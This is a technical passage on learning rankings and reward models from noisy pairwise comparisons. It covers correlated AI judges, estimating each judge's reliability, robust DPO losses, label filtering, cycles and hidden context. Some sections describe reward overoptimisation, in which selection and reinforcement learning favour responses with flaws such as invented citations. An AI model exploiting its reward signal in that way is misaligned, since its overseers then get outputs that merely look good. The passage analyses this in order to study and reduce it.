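In the example above, ρ is 0.34, so 11 annotators are worth about 2.5 independent ones. As *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent annotators approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces random noise to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the combined verdict is steadier but not much more accurate.

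AI judges share many errors. Kohli found that nine of them were worth only 2.2 independent votes on one language task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that 21 combinations of AI model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel was no better than its best judge.

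Human annotators seem to be less alike than AI judges. Kohli estimates that they provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three tasks, more than any number of equally correlated AI judges could provide. But Kohli treated the human majority's answer as correct, so any error that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

If some judges are better than others, it makes sense to give their votes more weight. Perhaps surprisingly, we can often work out who is better without knowing any right answers. If the errors of judges *i* and *j* are independent, then

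2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*p*ᵢ)(1 − 2*p*ⱼ).

Three judges give three such equations with three unknown error rates. Suppose Ann and Ben agree 74 percent of the time, Ann and Cleo 58 percent, and Ben and Cleo 56 percent. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*p*)² = 0.64 for Ann, so her error rate is 10 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent for Ben and 40 percent for Cleo.

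Dawid and Skene published a general method for this in 1979. It allows more than two possible answers, and each judge can have different error rates for different answers.

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their answers with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
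4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, combines this idea with the Bradley–Terry model. Each judge has a probability η of reporting the result the model would generate, and otherwise reports the opposite. A judge with η = 0.8 therefore gets at least 20 percent of comparisons wrong, however far apart the items are.

That is a poor description of someone who misses only small differences. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, instead multiply the gap between two scores by a number γ for each judge, so that judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* with probability

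1 / (1 + *e*^−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

A judge with γ near zero is guessing, while one with a large γ is decisive even about close pairs. The method estimates the scores and every judge's γ together by maximum likelihood. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula but divides the score gap by a noise level for each judge, and uses the judges' stated probabilities instead of simple wins and losses.

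The gains from estimating judges' reliability depend on how much the judges differ. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models from Chatbot Arena using ten AI judges. Treating the judges equally gave a correlation of 0.970 with the ranking from human votes, and estimating their reliability raised it to 0.996. In simulations, the 95 percent confidence intervals from the model that treated judges equally contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

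Qian and colleagues found a smaller improvement on news summaries. With eight AI judges, their method's average correlation with human scores was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and 0.484 for Crowd-BT. Judges the method weighted more heavily also produced fewer cycles (correlation about 0.9), so the weights largely measure how consistent a judge is with one ranking.

Consistency is evidence of reliability only if the judges are not consistently wrong. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, error rates of 90, 80 and 60 percent would produce the same agreement as 10, 20 and 40 percent, so the method has to assume that judges are mostly right.

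The method can also estimate error rates wrongly when only some judges share a bias. Suppose Ann and Ben always choose the longer answer, which is the better one 60 percent of the time, while Cleo ignores length and is right 90 percent of the time. Ann and Ben always agree, and each agrees with Cleo 58 percent of the time. The three equations then give error rates of zero for Ann and Ben and 42 percent for Cleo. The true rates are 40, 40 and 10 percent, so the method would give Cleo, the most accurate judge, the least weight.

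Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without right answers to check against, nobody can distinguish "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority". Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the scores and each judge's γ, and leave shared bias to future work.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a further term for systematic differences in what judges favour. In their example, a coding expert prefers a correct but terse program, while two generalists prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. Pooling the three judges' answers gives the correct program only a 31 percent chance of winning, and collecting more comparisons only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. Changing each judge's γ cannot fix this, because the expert and the generalists rank the two programs in opposite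 orders.

The added term keeps the expert's ranking visible alongside the consensus. But the consensus still puts the faulty program first, and nobody can tell from the comparisons alone which judge is the expert. Finding out requires running the code or testing the judges on questions with known answers. To test for a bias towards length, one can change the length of answers while keeping their quality the same, much as the researchers did with the lawyers' documents.

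Comparing judgements with known answers can reveal a bias that judges share, but reweighting the same judges may not correct it. Even when Kohli gave the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting access to the correct labels, they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. No weighting could have helped on the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong.

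## Training a reward model on noisy comparisons

A reward model learns from comparisons with all of these errors, and it gets far fewer comparisons per item than a public ranking does. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the two cases. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 AI models, so the average model had taken part in over 26,000 comparisons. In reward model training, the items are individual responses, and each usually appears in only one comparison.

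### One comparison per response

Sorting methods correct errors through indirect comparisons, which can reveal a mistake by forming a cycle. But if every response appears in only one pair, the labels can't form a cycle or contradict each other. Twenty responses in ten pairs have about 2.4 quadrillion orders that agree with all ten labels, so the most likely order is almost uninformative. Responses to different prompts are normally never compared. The trained reward model must also score new responses that nobody has judged.

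Reward models get around this by scoring features that responses share. A language model turns the prompt *x* and the response *y* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*, *y*), with 4,096 entries in one common model. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training only has to find the weights. If annotators tend to prefer answers that admit uncertainty, thousands of unconnected pairs provide evidence of that preference, and the model can apply it to a new response.

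The counting argument behind Braverman and Mossel's theorem also applies to scoring rules instead of orders. Suppose a wrong rule disagrees with the right one on 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, and each label has an independent 25 percent chance of being wrong. The probability that the wrong rule fits the labels at least as well as the right one is at most exp(−2 × 1,000 × (½ − ¼)²), or about 1 in 10^54. Training can therefore find a good rule even when a quarter of the labels are wrong and the comparisons can't be repeated, as long as there are not too many rules to choose from.

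Their limits on dislocation do not apply here, because they depend on comparing each item with many others near it. A reward model gives two responses with the same features the same score, even if one is better. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network's score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, but they assumed that the true score is a smooth function of the features. If the features leave out something that matters, such as whether a cited source exists, the model cannot account for it, however many comparisons it is trained on.

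### The training loss

For each comparison, the standard training loss is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)),

where *y*_w is the response the annotator preferred, *y*_l is the other one, *r* is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice, so minimising the total is the same as maximum likelihood.

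The loss depends on the gap, which is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a gap of −2 gives a loss of 2.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Labels that conflict with the model's scores therefore have the most influence on training, and they include many of the wrong labels.

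As in any Bradley–Terry fit, the reward model's scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the zero can also differ between prompts, so a score cannot be assumed to mean the same thing for every prompt.

### Flips at a constant rate

Suppose annotators would choose response A over response B with probability *P*, and a slip then reverses the label with probability ε, which is the same for every pair. The share of labels that favour A is

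(1 − ε)*P* + ε(1 − *P*) = (1 − 2ε)*P* + ε.

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, a true preference of 90 percent appears in the data as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74 percent. The reward gap, which is the log-odds of the preference, shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference for A | Observed preference | True gap | Observed gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
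| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

The better response still wins more than half the labels, so the ranking doesn't change. The margins shrink, and wide margins shrink most, because no observed margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

Smaller margins don't matter when a developer only needs to know which response scores higher, but they do matter in reinforcement learning, which balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the language model changes less than it should. A developer can partly offset this by lowering the penalty.

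Because the shrinkage is uneven, the observed gaps do not add up along a chain as the true gaps do, so a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit them all exactly. The imperfect fit can distort the relative weights of the features. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this does not happen if the features are normally distributed, but the features of real text may not be.

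Early work on learning from human feedback used a fixed error rate. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues assumed that people had a 10 percent chance of answering at random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5 percent. The disagreement rates in the previous section suggest that errors are more common and less evenly distributed than this assumes.

### Flips that depend on the content

The order can reverse if the mistakes favour one kind of response. Suppose 60 percent of annotators would prefer a concise answer to a long one if they read both carefully. Of that 60 percent, three in ten skim the answers and pick the long one, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. The concise answer then gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the labels. Only 18 percent of the labels are wrong, slightly fewer than in the table above, but the worse answer gets most of the labels.

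When annotators mistakenly prefer longer answers, the reward model learns that length is good and gives higher scores to long answers elsewhere, including answers to questions on which the annotators made no mistakes. An error about one pair can therefore affect every response with the same feature, whereas in sorting it affects the order of a few items.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which ε varies with the content of the pair. If ε is known for each pair, the formula above can be solved for *P*. But ε is hard to determine, because a real preference for long answers and a habit of choosing them by mistake can produce exactly the same labels. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as questions with known answers.

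### Changing the loss

Several methods for handling randomly flipped labels keep all the data and change the loss. *L* denotes the ordinary loss on the recorded label, and *L*′ denotes the loss on the reversed label.

*Label smoothing* treats each label as if it were only partly certain:

(1 − ε)*L* + ε*L*′.

With ε at 0.2, the smoothed loss for a single pair is smallest when the gap is 1.39. The ordinary loss would keep widening the gap without limit, so a large network could become as confident about the wrong labels as about the right ones. But smoothing does not undo the flips. They have already shrunk the margins, and smoothing shrinks them further, turning the observed 74 percent into 64 percent and the gap of 1.05 into 0.59.

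*The corrected loss* undoes the shrinkage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define it as

((1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′) / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other and the flip probability ε is 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it was flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

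The correction increases the variance of the loss. The ordinary loss on that clean label is always 0.13, while the corrected loss has a standard deviation of 1.33 at a flip rate of 20 percent and 4.9 at 40 percent. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified language model, that flips at rate ε multiply the bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, keeping it fixed takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

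*The flip likelihood* puts the flips into the probability model itself:

−log((1 − ε)σ(gap) + εσ(−gap)).

The three remedies behave differently when a label contradicts the model. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap in favour of the labelled winner when ε = 0.2.

| Current gap in favour of the labelled winner | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
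| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Corrected loss | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Smoothing subtracts ε from the ordinary force, while the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it and so never stops widening reward gaps. This is harmless if the model is too simple to fit each pair separately, but a large network can lower the loss without limit by memorising the labels. The flip likelihood almost ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts, treating it as a probable error. This works well if the model is already roughly right, but badly if the model has learned a bias and the label is one of the few that could correct it.

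All three need a value for ε, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing by testing several values on held-out data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses whose values on a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant, such as σ(−gap). Random flips multiply the average of such a loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so the same rewards minimize it whatever ε is. However, the average of σ(−gap) keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of a response that wins more than half the time, so this loss can recover the order of two responses but not the size of the difference.

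### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, without training a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the usual objective of a high score with a penalty for drifting. The best language model under that objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by *e*^(*r*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore work backwards from the probabilities to the scores. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving

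gap = β × (log(π(*y*_w)/π₀(*y*_w)) − log(π(*y*_l)/π₀(*y*_l))),

where π is the probability of a response under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. DPO puts this gap into the ordinary training loss.

The same substitution works for the other losses. DPO with label smoothing is called conservative DPO (cDPO), and DPO with the corrected loss is called robust DPO (rDPO). In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' tests on film reviews and on conversations with an AI assistant, ordinary DPO got worse at high flip rates, and rDPO held up better than both DPO and cDPO.

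*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated random flips at rates from 0 to 40 percent, using 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and repeating each setting 100 times. The simulations suggest that robust methods can improve only the size of the margins and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, since ordinary DPO already gets the relative weights of normally distributed features right. The paper's own method had a relative error of 0.381, barely below the 0.385 for the flip likelihood.

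### Leaving suspect labels out

Another approach is to find the labels that are probably wrong and train on the rest. The optimal-transport method that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, called SelectiveRM, drops labels that disagree with those of similar responses. (Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost.)

1. Turn each prompt and response into a fixed list of features.
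2. For every label and every prediction by the reward model, calculate a matching cost. It is the squared distance between the two sets of features plus the loss from comparing the label with the prediction.
3. Find the cheapest matching that covers only part of the data. If an estimated 20 percent of labels are wrong, match 80 percent.
4. Train on the matched labels, and repeat with the updated model.

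A wrong label tends to be hard for a reward model to match, because the model makes the opposite prediction for similar responses. Wrong labels are therefore likely to be among those the model does not match.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after flipping 20 percent of the training labels. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | A standard loss correction | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
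|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

An earlier method also achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training. The researchers then used the reward models to train language models, and another AI model judged how safely the language models responded to attempts to elicit harmful content. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7 to 74.5 percent on one set of attacks and from 21.7 to 26.8 percent on another.

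The researchers divided scores for single responses into high and low and used these as labels, so the tests don't quite measure learning from comparisons. The features in the main test came from an existing reward model and may already have separated good responses from bad ones, which would make wrong labels easier to spot. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes clean labels are more consistent than wrong ones. Like Cleanlab, it can therefore reject correct labels when most annotators share a bias.

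### More labels or more pairs

A developer who can pay for 30,000 labels could collect one for each of 30,000 pairs, or three for each of 10,000 pairs and take the majority. If each label has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 10.4 percent of the time.

The rule from the corrected loss allows a rough comparison of the two plans. If flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², then *n* noisy pairs are worth about *n*(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The 30,000 single labels are worth 10,800 clean pairs, and the 10,000 majorities about 6,300. Single labels are also better at an error rate of 40 percent, where they are worth 1,200 clean pairs and the majorities about 880. Repetition makes each label more reliable, but a new pair provides evidence about the same feature weights and also gives the model a new example.

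Labelling each pair three times can be better than labelling more pairs once if new pairs are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each prompt. At an error rate of 20 percent, three labels per pair are better when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. At 40 percent, the threshold is about 0.7 times. Repeated labels are also useful in the test data, and on a sample of the training data to estimate the error rate. Neither approach removes errors that the annotators share.

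The choice of pairs can matter as much as their number. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed, an annotator of a certain ability labels 67.5 percent of random pairs correctly. Doubling the spread of quality raises this to 77.8 percent, the same accuracy an annotator twice as sensitive to differences would achieve with the original spread.

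The experiment testing this used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. When each pair consisted of the two responses in the middle of a quality ranking of ten, the reward model trained on the labels was often of little use. Comparing responses to different prompts worked much better, because those differed more in quality. Random pairs of responses to the same prompt were nearly as similar in quality as the middle ones, so the problem is probably common. However, people might find it harder to compare a poem with a tax calculation than to compare two poems. The simulated annotator would not have this difficulty, because it scored each response separately.

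Pairs can also be too far apart in quality to be very informative. By the standard statistical measure that Liu and colleagues use, the information in a comparison is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that one response wins. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one response wins 99 percent of the time. The information also grows with the difference between the two responses' features, so the most useful pairs are close in quality but have very different features.

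### Experiments with added noise

Researchers usually measure the effect of wrong labels by flipping some of the labels in an existing dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares methods at added flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 percent. But the dataset already contains errors before any labels are flipped. If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 20 percent at random would leave 35 percent wrong.

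Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10 percent of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy on 8,552 test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61 percent when 30 percent were flipped. The average margin fell much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16 percent for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

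The formula for constant flips predicts the steady accuracy, since random flips shrink the margins but preserve the order. It also predicts that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25 percent, which lies between Wu's two figures. Wu treats the steady accuracy as a warning that the usual test misses damage, and the warning is fair because the models did change in other ways. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 20 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and the correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

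Wu also flipped 30 percent of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. The models learned almost nothing when the flipped pairs were those with the smallest margins, and flipping those with the largest margins did much less harm. This is surprising because mistakes on distant pairs did more damage in Brocai and Becker's simulation. The result may depend on how Wu measured the margins, and it needs replication.

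Random errors also did limited harm in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones reduced average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. An arbitrary label is right about half the time by chance, so this is roughly like flipping a quarter of all the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels with persistent errors, 33.6 percent of them wrong, and found the same trend across model sizes as with perfect labels. The paper's theory also predicts the same trend under noise, but only with more comparisons.

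The best loss function may depend on the error rate. Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry loss with a simpler method that ignores the pairing and learns to predict whether a response won or lost. They varied the error rate from 5 to 38 percent, using 40,000 simulated labels per run. The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, but the simpler method's performance fell less as errors increased.

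Almost all of these experiments add errors at random, which is the easiest kind to tolerate. Real mistakes can be systematic and still go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only months after the dataset's release, by looking at the data. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### Why the highest score is the least reliable

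A reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the responses it scores highest. In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes *N* responses to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. That response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 64 scores will average about 3.3, of which half, about 1.66, is true quality and the rest is error. Choosing the response with the highest true quality would give an average quality of 2.34.

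Label noise makes this worse by shrinking margins. If flipped labels halve the part of the score that reflects quality and leave the random error unchanged, the reward model's accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75 to 65 percent, but the average quality of the selected response falls by more than a third, from 1.66 to 1.05.

In that example, a larger *N* still gives better responses, though the scores exaggerate the improvement. The outcome is worse if a few of the errors are very large. Suppose 1 percent of responses have some flaw, such as an invented but impressive citation, that earns them an enormous undeserved score. The highest-scoring of 64 responses then has a 47 percent chance of having the flaw, and the highest-scoring of 500 has a 99 percent chance. The flaw occurs in only about 2 percent of random pairs, so it would barely affect measured pairwise accuracy.

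Wu tested selection with 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. As the share of flipped labels rose, choosing the highest-scoring response helped less, and at 50 percent it didn't help at all. Yet the top score from every flawed reward model kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment shows only the effect of the added errors, not of any already in those labels.

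Reinforcement learning applies the same selection repeatedly. As the language model learns to score highly, it produces more text of kinds that were rare or absent in the training comparisons, where the reward model's errors may be larger. The responses can become repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated in style. This is one reason to penalise drift from the starting model.

Liu and colleagues describe two further precautions. The first is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a response has to score well across them. The second is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, which makes responses with uncertain scores less likely to be chosen. Both work best against errors that differ between reward models. Models trained on the same comparisons tend to share the annotators' consistent mistakes, and their scores will then agree and show little uncertainty even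 though they are wrong.

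## When there is no single true order

Most of the results so far assume that a true order exists and that any comparison contradicting it is an error. If annotators want different things, there may be no such order, and a method that assumes one will count some people's honest preferences as mistakes. A cycle can be a sign of this problem, since no ranking can agree with every result in it, but ordinary error also produces cycles.

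### Three causes of cycles

Suppose the true order of three items is A, B, C, and each comparison is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the comparison between A and C is the only wrong one, or if it is the only right one. The total probability is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*).

At an error rate of 25 percent, an expected 18.75 percent of triples are cyclic. A list of 1,000 items then contains about 31 million cyclic triples, even though it has a true order. The expected share peaks at 25 percent, when every answer is a coin toss.

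A judge who weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without making any mistakes. This can happen, for example, when the judge prefers whichever response does better on at least two of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge prefers A to B for its accuracy and tone, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its brevity and tone, and would give the same answers if asked again. Elkind and Shah had such cases in mind when they allowed the true preferences to be cyclic.

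If we replace the three criteria with three voters, the same table shows Condorcet's voting paradox. Each voter has a consistent order, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea back to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. If three voters each picked one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 percent) would produce a cycle.

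Counting cycles does not reveal which cause is at work. The usual measure is Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, define as

1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

The five-item example in the first section had one cyclic triple out of a maximum of five, so its coefficient is 0.8. In a long list, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, and deciding every comparison by coin toss produces about that many. A low coefficient could therefore come from guessing or from a systematic pattern.

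Repeating the comparisons is more informative. If errors occur independently in each comparison, the cycles they cause disappear as the majorities become reliable. Cycles caused by several criteria, by groups with different orders, or by persistent errors remain, so a stable cycle does not prove that the truth is cyclic.

### Cycles in AI judges

Researchers have found cycles in the choices of many AI judges. Pokharel and colleagues report that Yi Xu and others (2025) found these cycles to be more common when the items are close in quality. We would expect the same pattern from random error around a single order, since errors are most common on close pairs.

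*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) examined 3,600 sets of results, each covering one AI judge, seven closely matched AI systems and five questions. The majority results contained at least one cycle in 34.7 percent of the sets. This rate ranged from 22 to 41 percent across groups of systems.

That figure counts every set in which at least one of the 35 triples forms a cycle, so it can be high even if cycles are rare. Independent errors on 3 percent of the pairs would produce a cycle in about 36 percent of such sets. The judges also gave each answer a score, so their results on a single question could not contain a cycle. Cycles appeared only when the researchers combined the results from five questions, each with its own consistent order, which is Condorcet's paradox with questions in place of voters.

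Pokharel and colleagues tested three models on ranking people for homelessness services and emergency treatment, measuring both consistency within a run and stability between runs. A judge can be perfectly consistent but unstable if it produces a new order each time, or stable but inconsistent if it repeats the same cycle. Llama was always the most consistent, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings.

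Chawla and colleagues tested whether one noisy order could explain such choices. They gave seven open-weight language models every pair from four sets of 50 items: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in the path of a runaway car. They presented each pair in both orders and with several wordings. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

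If each item has one score and independent noise from the same distribution, win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition described earlier. In nearly all cases, the language models violated it by more than sampling error could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of presentation fixed.

They then fitted a mixture model in which each answer comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry orders, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Each answer also has some chance of being decided by a coin toss. To check that the extra orders were not just fitting noise, they hid all the results for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden results at least as well as a single order did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes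 and city populations.

Answers can need several latent orders to fit them even when a true order exists. Cities have a true order by population, yet four of the seven models gave answers that needed more than one latent order. DeepSeek-R1 14B's latent orders seem to be wrong in different ways, since two of them place Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third and the dominant one places it forty-first.

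The moral dilemmas are more likely to reflect real disagreement. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers, 59 percent of comparisons came from an order that protects children and pregnant women. Another 26 percent came from one that protects law-abiding, high-status people at their expense, and 15 percent from a third order. Gemma 4 31B had a single order, which resembled the largest human one. The researchers acknowledge that nothing outside the comparisons confirms these latent orders, and that correlated errors could produce similar patterns.

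Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat cycles as a sign of unreliable judging. They reword each prompt in several ways, compare all the AI systems under each wording, and discard the wordings that produce too many cycles. They then fit one ranking to the rest. This makes sense if the cycles come from an unstable judge, but if they come from real trade-offs between the answers, the filter removes the prompts that have no clear order, and the ranking describes only the others. A judge that always prefers longer answers would also pass the filter, because it would produce no cycles.

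A model can also keep the cycles and still produce one list. Liu and colleagues describe each system with two numbers instead of one, which we can picture as an arrow on a page. One system tends to beat another if the shorter turn from its arrow to the other is anticlockwise, so arrows spread around a full circle form a cycle. Their method adds an extra arrow that cancels the sum of the others, then lists the systems anticlockwise from it. They proved that this gives the most likely order, which is usually hard to find, whenever two numbers per system describe the odds exactly. The resulting list still has to contradict part of every cycle.

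### When disagreement looks like noise

Disagreement can also matter when there are no cycles. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers according to their own order, and the developers pool the answers without recording who gave them.

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. If we assume a constant error rate, the most likely order is A, B, C, and the minority's answers about A count as errors. But B has the highest average win rate, at 70 percent, because it gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C. A averages 60 percent and C averages 20 percent.

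A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts B first.

| Comparison | Share of answers | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that B will usually beat A, although most people prefer A. No set of scores can match all three percentages, so the fitted scores are based on total wins, as described earlier.

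Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general when the data omit something that affects the answers. They call the missing information hidden context, which could be who the annotator was, which criterion they used or what mood they were in. The fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

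The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures a unique solution. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately, because their data is limited and their scores depend on features that responses share.

In the example, the winner can depend on which comparisons the developers collect, even if nobody changes their mind. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A first if the data contain more than twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each of the other pairs. Removing C also puts A first.

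B's victory may be correct even if a true answer exists. Elkind and Shah showed that when each comparison is barely better than a coin toss, the item most likely to be the best is a Borda winner. In their model, if ten voters split six to four as in the example, B is more likely to be the best item when the error rate is above about 45 percent, and A is more likely when it is lower. B's unanimous wins over C are good evidence of its quality if the narrow results against A could easily be luck.

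The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall below 60 percent and A would come first.

### What comparisons leave out

Whether A or B would be better for people overall depends on how strongly they feel, which their choices do not reveal. The table gives two possible sets of values for the same two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

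| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: majority | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case: minority | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First case: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Second case: majority | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second case: minority | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second case: average | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Both cases produce the same comparisons, but B has the highest average value in one and A has the highest in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

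They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices will discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grants. This saves most users a small inconvenience but could seriously harm poorer students. The Borda count misses this difference because it uses only a response's place in each person's order. The researchers point out that ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard, since catering to those with the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

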